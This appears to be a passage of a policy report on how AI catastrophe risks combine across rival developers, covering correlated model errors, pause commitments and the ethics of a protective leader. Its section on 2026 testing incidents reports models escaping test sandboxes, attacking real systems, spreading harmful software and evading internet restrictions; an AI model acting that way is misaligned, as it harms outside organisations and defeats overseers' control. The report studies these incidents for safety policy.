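The best-shot rule creates a game of chicken. A project that expects its rival to build a safe, protective system could skip months of expensive tests, and the rival could do the same. If both skip the tests, neither builds the protective system that each expected from the other.

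AI differs from the usual best-shot examples because the protector may gain control over others. A project that protects the world from dangerous AI may get to decide which other projects are dangerous, whereas a country that diverts an asteroid gains no control over other countries. Each side would like to be the protector but would also like to avoid the work of making a system safe. Rivals may therefore compete for the role while neglecting the safety work it requires.

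Each project can also sincerely believe that it is the safe one. Suppose two projects each carry a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe, but each thinks its own risk is only 10% and expects to take the lead and then have a 51% chance of being able to protect everyone. Each calculates that continuing lowers the world's risk from 20% to 18.8%. The risk is actually 27.8% if both continue, and either could reduce it to 20% by stopping. Tan's "saviour premium" would also push both towards continuing. As with the unilateralist's curse, the project most eager to volunteer may be the one that has most underestimated its own danger.

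### Who gets to be the protector?

In Varian's best-shot model, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does the work. That rule might pick a suitable country to divert an asteroid, but the AI project with the most to gain from winning might be neither the safest nor the best defended against theft, nor the one that others would trust.

An independent body could test the rivals' claims by examining each system against the same standard, and could recommend that governments deny chips or customers to any project that failed or refused. This would help most if the rivals honestly disagreed about which of them was safer. But they would have to trust the inspectors, and a state whose project failed would have a strong reason to reject the result.

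A rival that doesn't accept the protector may see preparations to defend the world as preparations to attack the rival itself. It could then speed up, steal the system or, as Katzke and Futerman fear, bomb the data centres. In the example with 80% for each condition, continuing lowered the world's risk from 20% to 18.8%. If the leader's plan frightened the rival into taking more risks, so that *r* rose from 20% to 25%, continuing would instead raise the world's risk to 21%. If the rival also sped up, the leader would be less likely to finish in time.

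*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* therefore argues that it is better for many people and institutions to change the world's course together than for a single laboratory to plan to do it alone. The essay acknowledges that this requires much more coordination, but predicts that it would involve less extreme risk-taking and make relations between laboratories and militaries safer. For instance, a company that discovered a dangerous capability could demonstrate it to officials who had doubted it was possible, and governments could then restrict every project, including the company's own. If the world needs a way to shut down hardware in an emergency, a public authority, rather than a competitor, could hold that power.

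Those who favor letting one leading project protect everyone can answer that governments may be too slow or too divided. A laboratory that had a safe system and knew that a dangerous one was weeks away could hardly wait for a treaty. This is a serious argument for acting alone in such an emergency, but a weaker one for planning to do so from the start, because the plan may make rivals hurry.

Rivals could avoid choosing a protector by building the system together. One participant in the debate with Davidson and Hadshar thought the case for merging the American and Chinese projects was probably stronger than the case for merging the American ones, because the US government can regulate competition between American companies but not its own competition with China. Others thought the two countries were very unlikely to agree, and one asked what would stop either from passing everything it learned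 to a secret national project.

### A protector strong enough to dominate

A system that can stop every rival can probably do much else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an advantage large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". The people who control such a system could use it to seize power. If they lose control of it, nobody else will have a system strong enough to resist it. According to one reply to the urn argument, a misaligned system without equals is more worrying than misaligned systems in a world that also contains powerful aligned ones.

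The calculations so far leave out deliberate abuse of power. A dictatorship run by the winner isn't a catastrophe as defined here, because the winner benefits from it, but everyone else might find it about as bad. In the 80% example, the leader lowers the world's risk by 1.2 percentage points and protects everyone 46% of the time. If domination is as bad as catastrophe, a 3% chance that a successful protector would abuse its position is enough to cancel that reduction in risk.

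A rival that finished alone would have the same opportunity, however, so the two should be compared on how likely each is to abuse it. Defenders of the protective leader also distinguish between ending an emergency and governing the world afterwards. The leader could promise to do only what was needed to stop dangerous projects and leave all larger decisions to a legitimate process that gave people time to change their minds. But others would have to accept this promise in advance, and nobody could enforce it once the leader had the power to stop every rival.

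Davidson and Hadshar are "very concerned" that one project could gain a decisive advantage, but think good safeguards could make this very unlikely. They suggest outside oversight of how the leader trains and uses its systems. They would also require the leader to offer cheap access to systems almost as good as its best, and to sell rivals the full models it trained with a tenth as much effective computing power.

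Keeping rivals close in this way makes it harder for the leader to dominate them, but also harder to stop them, and the most ambitious version of the protective argument requires the leader to be able to stop them. The safeguards fit better with a more modest version, in which the leader spreads safe systems widely and many people use them to defend themselves. This version gives the leader less power to abuse, but no way to force a careless rival to stop.

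## Evidence on how AI risks combine

Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so nobody can measure directly how the risks of separate projects combine. Smaller failures give some hints.

The weakest-link rule is more accurate if projects tend to fail for the same reasons, and the summation rule if they fail for different reasons. Both rules assume that nobody can contain a failure. If a sound system can contain one, the first-system or best-shot rule fits better. It also matters whether dangerous capabilities spread, because careless projects may acquire capabilities that a careful project developed.

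### Separating shared causes from a project's own

Suppose two projects each have a 10% risk of failure, and either failure is enough for a catastrophe. If the failures are independent, the risk to the world is 19%. Now suppose 8 of each project's 10 percentage points come from a single cause that would make both fail, such as a flaw in a training method they both use, and the other 2 come from causes of its own. The shared cause counts only once, so the total is about 8 + 2 + 2, or 12%. However the failures are related, the total must lie between 10% and 20%, the Boole–Fréchet bounds.

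| Points of risk from the shared cause | World risk if any failure is enough | Reduction if one project stops | Chance that both projects fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 19% | 9 points | 1% |
| 5 of 10 | 14.7% | 4.7 points | 5.3% |
| 8 of 10 | 12% | 2 points | 8% |
| 10 of 10 | 10% | 0 points | 10% |

When the two projects share 8 percentage points of risk, the world is safer than if they failed independently, but stopping one project achieves much less. Each project is also a less reliable backup for the other, because the chance that both fail is 8% instead of 1%.

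In this example, a project has an 80% chance of failing if its rival does. In the extended RAND game, with a cost of danger of 10, harmony turned into a stag hunt at that level. So if more than about four fifths of the risk is shared, a country in that game should join a race it can't prevent.

Shared causes also affect which safety work is useful. If one project finds the shared flaw and repairs only its own system, its own risk falls from 10% to about 2%, but the risk to the world stays at 12% because its rival's system still has the flaw. If it shares the repair with its rival, the world's risk falls to about 4%. A private repair is valuable only if one sound project can protect everyone, in which case it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 8% to 0.2%.

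### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models provide the most data on shared causes, because researchers can ask many of them the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

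Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more on their errors. But more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. This might be partly because accurate models only miss the trickiest questions, where one wrong answer is especially plausible.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to account for wrong answers that many models tend to choose. They put questions from ten benchmarks to 38 models, five times each. They then estimated how often each pair of models would make the same mistake, given how often each model erred and how often the other models chose each wrong answer. They scored each pair on a scale where 0 means the pair agreed as often as expected and 1 means it agreed as often as possible.

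Tieman and Markou also measured how differently the models write by how well a compression program could shorten text from two models together. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. So more diverse pairs shared fewer errors, but even the most diverse shared more than expected. The study only observed existing models, so it can't show whether making models more diverse would reduce shared errors.

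*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) comes closer to testing this. In 18,000 tasks, one AI agent passed its work to another, and the researchers varied whether the two ran on the same model. When both ran on the same model, both failed in 90% of the tasks in which either failed. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the link between their failures. If that model also came from a different vendor, there was no further detectable difference. The second agent can also fail because it received bad work from the first, so the comparison between same-model and different-model pairs is more informative than the 90% figure.

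Knowing how often each pair of projects fails together isn't enough to work out the risk for a larger group. Suppose three projects each have a 10% risk of failure and every pair fails together exactly 1% of the time, as independent projects would. The chance that all three fail could be anything from zero to 1%, compared with 0.1% under full independence. If any one failure is enough for catastrophe, this hardly matters, because the world's risk stays between 27% and 28%. But if the projects are backups for one another, the chance that they all fail could be ten times that 0.1%.

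Chen (2026) found such a gap in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed together on 5.2% of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The result rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong together. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models was unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 science questions, but inspection showed that only four of these were genuine shared errors. In one of them, all the models gave the energy of a reaction per mole when the answer key gave it per gram.

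Difficult questions can produce joint failures without any other shared cause. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a test of seven medical AI systems on 32 difficult patient cases, all seven failed 11 cases. On average, though, two systems had the same result (pass or fail) in 74% of cases, only slightly more often than the 67% expected if they had failed independently. More worryingly, on 9 of the test's 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option, so a doctor who asked a second system would often have got the same wrong answer.

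Even when one model is right, people may not know which. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, because models that erred usually made the same mistake. Similarly, if only one of several AI projects were sound, governments might not be able to tell which one to trust.

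### From wrong answers to catastrophes

These studies are evidence against assuming that projects fail independently. Conventional software has the same problem. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed together.

But we can't tell from the studies how much catastrophic risk is shared. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.43 between the successes and failures of six companies' models on 41 questions. If catastrophes were equally correlated, two projects with a 10% risk each would carry a combined risk of about 15%, and stopping one would remove about 5 percentage points, compared with 9 if the risks were independent. The correlation stayed positive when the grading method changed, but its size varied. Wrong answers are also common, and the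 overlap between them may not be a good guide to the overlap between rare disasters.

A catastrophe would probably require more than a model's mistake. It might also depend on how quickly a company deployed the system, what safeguards it used and what it allowed the system to do. Rival companies can differ on all three even if their models make the same errors. But companies increasingly use AI to check other AI, and if both models share a blind spot, the checker could miss the other's error.

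### What the 2026 testing incidents had in common

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had reached external computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Some of these cases shared a cause that lay in both a contractor's test set-up and the models.

OpenAI disclosed the first case on July 21, in which its models broke out of an isolated test environment and entered systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model and says the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

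Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had entered the systems of three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), all three occurred in tests run with Irregular, a contractor that assesses the security risks of AI models. Anthropic's instructions said there was no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later review of 481 million transcripts found four cases, all in evaluations by the same partner.

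On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had also reached the internet through a mistake in Irregular's set-up, and that incidents at other companies came from the same testing environment. The test's fictional target had the same name as a real website, a coincidence Anthropic also describes in its most serious incident. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the problem affected several customers and that different models attacked the real site. Models from rival companies therefore seem to have attacked the same site because of the same oversight.

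The Record reports that Meta also confirmed Irregular's involvement in an incident, and that a spokesperson for Irregular called the cases at the three companies "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) likewise reports that Meta's models compromised an outside organisation during Irregular's tests. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Irregular lists Google as a customer too, but that doesn't show that the same mistake affected Google's models.

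ITPro also writes that all the incidents revealed so far involved Irregular's test environment, which isn't right. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident was separate, and it also describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately switched on internet access.

| Case | Who ran the test | How the models reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face incident | OpenAI | They exploited security flaws |
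| Anthropic, three incidents | Anthropic with Irregular | A set-up mistake left access open |
| OpenAI, August disclosure | Irregular | A set-up mistake left access open |
| Meta | Irregular | A set-up mistake left access open |
| OpenAI and another developer | UK AISI | The testers provided access |

Irregular says the disclosures after July 30 concern a single test scenario, while Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular doesn't give the total number of incidents in its account, an omission noted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. So the set-up error is well established as a common cause, but it is less clear how many failures it explains.

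The shared cause didn't fully determine the outcome. According to Irregular, the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's three models also behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. The oldest kept attacking, another convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases, but they fit the common-cause split, because an open connection exposed every model while the outcome also depended on the model.

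One project's lapse can also contribute to another's, even when the two have no shared cause. In the AISI tests, an OpenAI model used an access credential that another developer's model had left in public view.

The record on containment is mixed. AISI contained the activity three days after the evaluation began, within about an hour of detecting it. One of Anthropic's models published harmful software. An automatic defence removed it after about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusion. No safe AI system intervened in the way the best-shot rule describes, though ordinary security measures limited the harm.

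None of these cases was a catastrophe, and they can't show whether anyone could contain a far more capable system that was trying to avoid detection. The developers had also switched off some of the protections they use in released products. Anthropic believes those protections would have blocked the behavior.

The timing of the disclosures may also make the failures look more connected than they were. Anthropic started looking because of OpenAI's announcement, although its earliest incident dated from April. The reports could have clustered in one summer because that was when companies were searching. But shared causes also have an advantage, because one company's discovery can help its rivals. Irregular disabled the faulty evaluation, and Anthropic paused its evaluations and built a system to block escape attempts during the pause, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*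 describes.

### When one project equips others

The number of projects can grow. A trained model consists of a long list of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run it without the original developer's safeguards. A thief could take the weights, or the developer could publish them, as some do. Either way, a project that would never cause a catastrophe itself may lead to new projects that would cause one.

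Suppose a project has a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe directly. There is a 30% chance that someone steals its weights, and if that happens, a 20% chance that the people who get them cause a catastrophe. The total risk is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 7.9%

This total is higher than the risk from a project with a 5% direct risk and perfect security. Halving the chance of theft lowers the total to 4.9%, while halving the direct risk lowers it only to 6.9%. Comparing how well companies train their models can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about which company adds the most danger.

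If the developer published the weights instead, and the people who got them had the same 20% risk, the total would be 21.6%. More people would have them, so the risk could be higher still, and the developer couldn't recall them the way it could withdraw a service that turned out to be dangerous. But publication also gives the weights to people who want to study the system or defend against it, which theft usually doesn't.

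Most of the danger from theft comes from the leading projects, however careful they are, because thieves have little reason to steal a system when a better one is publicly available. If a leader stops, thieves have nothing new to steal from it, but the danger barely changes if a project far behind the frontier stops. This counts against the argument that the most careful leader should be the last to hold back, unless its security is as good as its safety work.

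The best openly released models have usually trailed the best closed ones by months rather than years, though the gap depends on which abilities people compare. A short lag limits what one company's restraint can achieve. If open models are nine months behind and keep improving at the same pace, they will overtake a leader that pauses for a year. But open developers may be learning from the leader's methods and products, so a pause could slow them too. If their progress slowed by half, they would need eighteen months to catch up.

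Open release can also make failures overlap. When many developers build on one published model, they may inherit the same flaw. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same architecture share more errors. Ten projects built on one model may therefore add much less risk of losing control than ten independent projects would. Sharing a model doesn't reduce the risk of deliberate misuse in the same way, because each group of users can have its own plan.

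### More than one route to catastrophe

A project can share almost all of one kind of risk with its rivals and almost none of another. *Against racing to AGI* describes five routes to catastrophe, which it defines as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take power.
- A group in control of obedient AI uses it to dominate everyone else.
- A state starts a war to stop a rival from building AGI.
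- Repeated disruptions weaken society until it collapses.
- People hand over more and more decisions to AI until they no longer control their institutions.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that these routes rest on different assumptions, so a reason to doubt one is not much of a reason to doubt the others.

The fourth route follows the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk. Rapid advances in AI cause one disruption after another, and each leaves society less able to cope with the next. No single project or event has to be catastrophic, but eventually a breakdown in one system spreads to others and people can't recover.

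This kind of harm can make a second racer more dangerous than the first. In the earlier game between two countries, suppose that the expected harm is 1 if one country races and 5 if both do, because society can absorb one set of disruptions but probably not two. If the positional gain from racing is 2, starting a race is worthwhile because the gain exceeds the harm of 1, but joining one is not, because it adds 4 to the harm. The game is therefore chicken, even though no safe project is protecting anyone. This result depends on disruption outpacing recovery. If people adapted well to early, smaller disruptions, they might cope better with later ones.

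Surveys of experts can't settle how the routes combine. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 risks. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no new precautions. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. But the categories overlap heavily, and if the same events counted under several of them, the chance could be as low as 21.5%.

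The survey also defines catastrophe much more loosely than this report does. It counts any financial loss of more than $100 billion, and such a loss need not harm every rival. The survey also groups weapons with cyberattacks, although their risks may combine differently across projects.

### A different rule for each hazard

Rival AI projects use similar methods, and their models have similar blind spots. This evidence of shared errors suggests that loss-of-control risk falls towards the weakest-link end of the range, but only if nobody can contain the failure. If a sound system could contain it, the first-system or best-shot rule would fit better. The incidents of 2026 provide almost no evidence on whether one could.

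An engineered pathogen is more likely to involve people who seek help from AI. They can try several systems and use whichever refuses least, so the risk depends on the provider with the weakest safeguards. If two companies have equally strong safeguards and one withdraws, attackers lose little by switching to the other. Theft and open release strengthen this effect, because a stolen or published system may have no safeguards. Defenders may also take months to respond, as the comparison of attack and defence suggested.

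Cyberattack risk is closer to summation, because many separate failures can each do some damage. Defenders have stopped some of these failures quickly, and a project that finds and repairs a widespread flaw also protects people unconnected to the project. It is less certain that cyberattacks could add up to a catastrophe for all rivals than that they could do serious harm.

Gradual breakdown also depends on the combined effect of all projects, but nobody knows the threshold at which it would happen. A single cautious company can't prevent it, though its restraint may give society more time to adapt.

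The table applies these judgments to two identical projects, using invented risk figures. Restraint here means stopping. In the loss-of-control row, nobody can contain a failure, and 3 of each project's 4 points of risk come from a shared cause.

| Hazard | Closest rule | Both projects continue | One project stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Near weakest-link | 5% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogen | Weakest-link | 3% | 3% |
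| Cyberattack | Summation | 4% | 2% |
| Gradual breakdown | Summation with a threshold | 4% | 1% |
| Total, adding small risks | | 16% | 10% |

Each project alone carries a 10% risk, but stopping one lowers the combined risk by only 6 points, from 16% to 10%. Half of that reduction comes from gradual breakdown, the hazard a single project is least likely to cause. Given the same numbers, someone worried mainly about engineered pathogens would conclude that stopping one project achieves nothing, while someone worried about gradual breakdown would conclude that it removes three quarters of the danger.

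## What companies and governments assume about restraint

Developers rarely name an aggregation rule, but their reasons for carrying on usually depend on one. A company that refuses to stop alone may think that stopping would leave the world's risk unchanged or raise it. The weakest-link rule supports the claim that risk would stay the same, as long as the company's project isn't the least safe. The claim that risk would rise requires the first-system or best-shot rule, or a rival that responds by taking more risk. In this debate, a "pause" usually means stopping for a time, while "pacing" means continuing more slowly.

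### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the necessary protections in place, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone, citing a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful ones could no longer study how to make AI safe, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen, and it kept the passage when it revised the policy in July.

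The phrase about the weakest protections sounds like the weakest-link rule, but under that rule a careful company's pause doesn't change the world's risk, because the least safe developer already sets it. In the earlier three-project example, the departure of the 5% project raised the world's risk only under the first-system and best-shot rules. Anthropic's conclusion therefore needs a premise about who finishes first, who can protect others or how rivals would react.

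Losing safety research could supply that premise. If the two projects fail independently, stopping the 5% project would make the world more dangerous if the loss of its research pushed the 20% project's risk above 24%. That could happen, but a company that pauses work on more powerful models can still study the ones it has. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into building AI well in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His remark weakens the company's argument against a short pause. During a long pause, a company might still lose the income and staff that its research depends on.

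Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a more modest claim. He told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were racing ahead, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. His claim requires only that stopping achieves too little to justify what the company would give up, which could be true under any of the rules.

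Anthropic also gave reasons unrelated to aggregation when it announced the change. It said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. It also said that some of the old policy's protections might be impossible for one company to achieve, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report describes as not currently possible. But a company that can't make a system secure can still decline to build it, so the difficulty of the standard is a reason to drop the promise only if not building it would do too little good.

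Some people had relied on the promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion of the change, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. This matters for later attempts at restraint because, in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a company's slower pace calms its rivals only if they believe it will last.

### Relative risk and added risk

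The new policy includes a procedure for cases where Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high but wants to continue. Anthropic will then publish what it calls a marginal risk analysis, in which it argues that the risks from its own systems are relatively low given the risks other developers unavoidably pose. Anthropic has to compare its safeguards with those of competitors, describe the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the analysis plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, another oversight body, have to approve it.

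A project can be much safer than its rivals and still add a lot of risk. If failures are independent, a project with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe adds 4 percentage points to the total risk when its rival has a 20% chance. To work out how much risk it adds, Anthropic would need to estimate how much its failures would overlap with its rivals' failures and how those rivals would respond if it stopped. The policy doesn't explicitly require either estimate.

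Every developer can also make this argument. If ten projects each have an independent risk of 5%, the world's risk is 40%. Each developer can truthfully claim that it raises the risk only from 37% to 40%, and that it can't control the rest. If all ten continue for this reason, the other developers' risks are unavoidable only because every developer acts as if they are.

Anthropic keeps some commitments to delay. If it has an AI system that could do the work of top research teams, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will hold back until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. This fits the first-system rule, because a leader can use up part of its lead without letting anyone else win. Like a player in a stag hunt, Anthropic will also delay if all competitors with such systems have strong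 safety measures and its own are worse.

The stag-hunt commitment applies only if every relevant competitor is careful. If six competitors each have an independent 90% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all six do is 53%. The policy does not commit Anthropic to delaying when the race is close and one competitor is careless, though Anthropic does promise to keep its existing protections against misuse in any case. Delaying in such a race would usually achieve nothing under the weakest-link rule, but it would still lower the risk under the summation rule.

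The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar provision. If a rival releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of danger. It must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is less specific and says that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

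OpenAI's reasoning works best for misuse, where the weakest-link rule is roughly right because criminals can switch systems. It works less well for loss of control, since a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own system easier to control. The condition about overall risk is also much stricter than the one about staying more protective than the rival. If the rival's risk is 20% and OpenAI lets its own rise from 5% to 15%, OpenAI is still the more protective of the two, but the world's risk rises from 24% to 32%, assuming independent failures.

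### Why ask everyone to slow down?

In July 2026 an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* drew attention to the idea of slowing AI progress so that alignment research could catch up. Amodei took up the phrase in his September essay. Pacing, as he describes it, doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He proposes three steps:

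1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, and Amodei's figures help explain why he wants other companies to join in the rest. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. If its rivals don't slow down, a company can take an extra year and still finish first only if it is more than a year ahead. With a three-month lead, it would need its rivals to delay by the other nine months. Amodei argues that coordination would provide the time without sacrificing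 commercial advantage or the American lead. In the RAND model's terms, the positional losses cancel out when everyone slows equally.

Amodei also wants to reach companies that would refuse to cooperate. For this reason, he calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method, in a passage from his essay quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Such regulation wouldn't cover companies abroad. He wants international coordination partly so that Chinese developers don't speed up while American ones slow down, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

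People who call for rival projects to slow down together could believe in any of the three rules. If two projects each carry a 10% risk and both halve it, the world's risk falls under every rule. If only one halves it, the world's risk still falls under every rule except the weakest-link rule, provided the careful project keeps pace with its rival. Someone who believes in summation can therefore support coordination because it reduces risk more than acting alone, while someone who believes in the weakest-link rule can support it because they think acting alone achieves nothing.

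The evaluators could provide the evidence that rivals in a stag hunt need, though they don't slow anybody down by themselves. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised on the same day to admit evaluators too. Rivals will only be reassured if they think the evaluators are independent. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, and alleges that METR, the research group Amodei gives as an example, has personal and financial ties to Anthropic's leadership.

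Critics see the proposal as a way to limit competition. The American Conservative expects the rules to crush smaller companies that can't afford to comply. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) regard the large companies' request for an antitrust exemption as a pretext. Even if the critics are right about the companies' motives, the pact could still make the world safer, since under the first-system rule fewer competitors can mean less danger. But an exemption broad enough to let companies agree on their pace could also let them agree on prices, which a safety agreement doesn't require.

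### The race to the top

Two months later, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This is a first-system argument about the advantage of building AI first as well as the danger. He also expects AI systems to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly, which is a version of the protective-leader argument.

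His main justification for Anthropic's existence is instead a "race to the top", in which a careful company publishes its safety methods, attracts the best staff and so pushes its competitors to become more careful. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he reports that the companies then take more interest in them. He insists that a race to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

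If Amodei is right, a company that keeps building AI reduces its rivals' risks by more than it adds, so it can lower the world's risk even under the summation rule. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can raise its rivals' standards without being the leader, though less strongly. Recruiting stories show that competitors copy some practices, but not whether the copying lowers risk by more than the extra speed raises it.

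Amodei also writes that if Anthropic concluded that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". This promise is hard to justify by marginal risk alone. When failures are independent, a project adds less risk the more dangerous its rivals are, so if every project were almost certain to cause a catastrophe, one company's departure would hardly change the chance of one. The promise makes more sense if Amodei thinks that stopping would persuade others to stop, or that a company shouldn't take part in a disaster even if it can't prevent it. Either reason could also justify stopping at lower levels of risk.

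Joe Benton, a former member of an Anthropic safety team, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped in a race, the Associated Press reports. They believe that if their companies stop, less conscientious people will replace them, and that if their companies continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

### What happened when companies held back

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times in 2026 after the Hugging Face incident. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes pausing part of its models' training for two weeks in August and holding back its largest planned training run until the end of that month. In September it paused training of its most capable models after one of its agents got round restrictions on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* (2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model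 after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

Anthropic went further at the end of November, less than two weeks after it went public. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks. Meanwhile, it moved technical staff to safety, alignment and security work. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei described the delays as costly and said no particular safety problem had caused them.

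These measures cover different dangers. Holding back a release makes it harder for criminals to misuse a model, but the company can still lose control of the model internally. The waiting period and the training delay address that danger more directly. A six-week delay is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. A company with a three-month lead could delay that long and still be ahead, even if no rival did the same.

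Rivals didn't visibly stop when OpenAI did. Anthropic continued to release models during the autumn, and Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30, two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. These releases aren't enough to show that restraint hands customers to competitors. No company develops a frontier model in two days, so Google would almost certainly have had Argon ready whatever OpenAI did. At most, OpenAI's decision could have affected when Google announced the model and how widely it offered it.

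The more hopeful reading, that the companies follow each other's example in holding back, has the same problem. Anthropic paused after OpenAI did, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators. But both had also just learned how badly their agents could behave, and both faced more attention from the public and from Washington. This could have led each of them to hold back without any influence from the other. Altman said pacing had already been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks before Amodei's essay.

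Better evidence would come from comparing what a company did after its rival paused with what it had planned before. If it shortened its safety tests or brought forward a training run, the pause probably did some harm. If it lengthened the tests, the rival's example may have helped. If it kept to its plans, that would suggest that the pause removed one source of risk without changing the others. Embedded evaluators could see such plans, though companies would have to let them publish what they found.

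### Washington and Beijing

President Trump has rejected a slowdown because he fears losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, summarises the president's view as a belief that whoever wins in AI wins altogether. This is a claim about positional gain, and it implies that the United States should race only if that gain exceeds the danger racing adds, which a large gain does not reduce.

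Anthropic likewise argues that democracies must lead in developing AI, and wants the United States to defend its advantage in computing power. Alongside his call for restraint, Amodei supports limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A longer lead would let American companies slow down for longer without being overtaken. But it would also give China less reason to trust an American offer of joint restraint, because China would be agreeing to stay behind.

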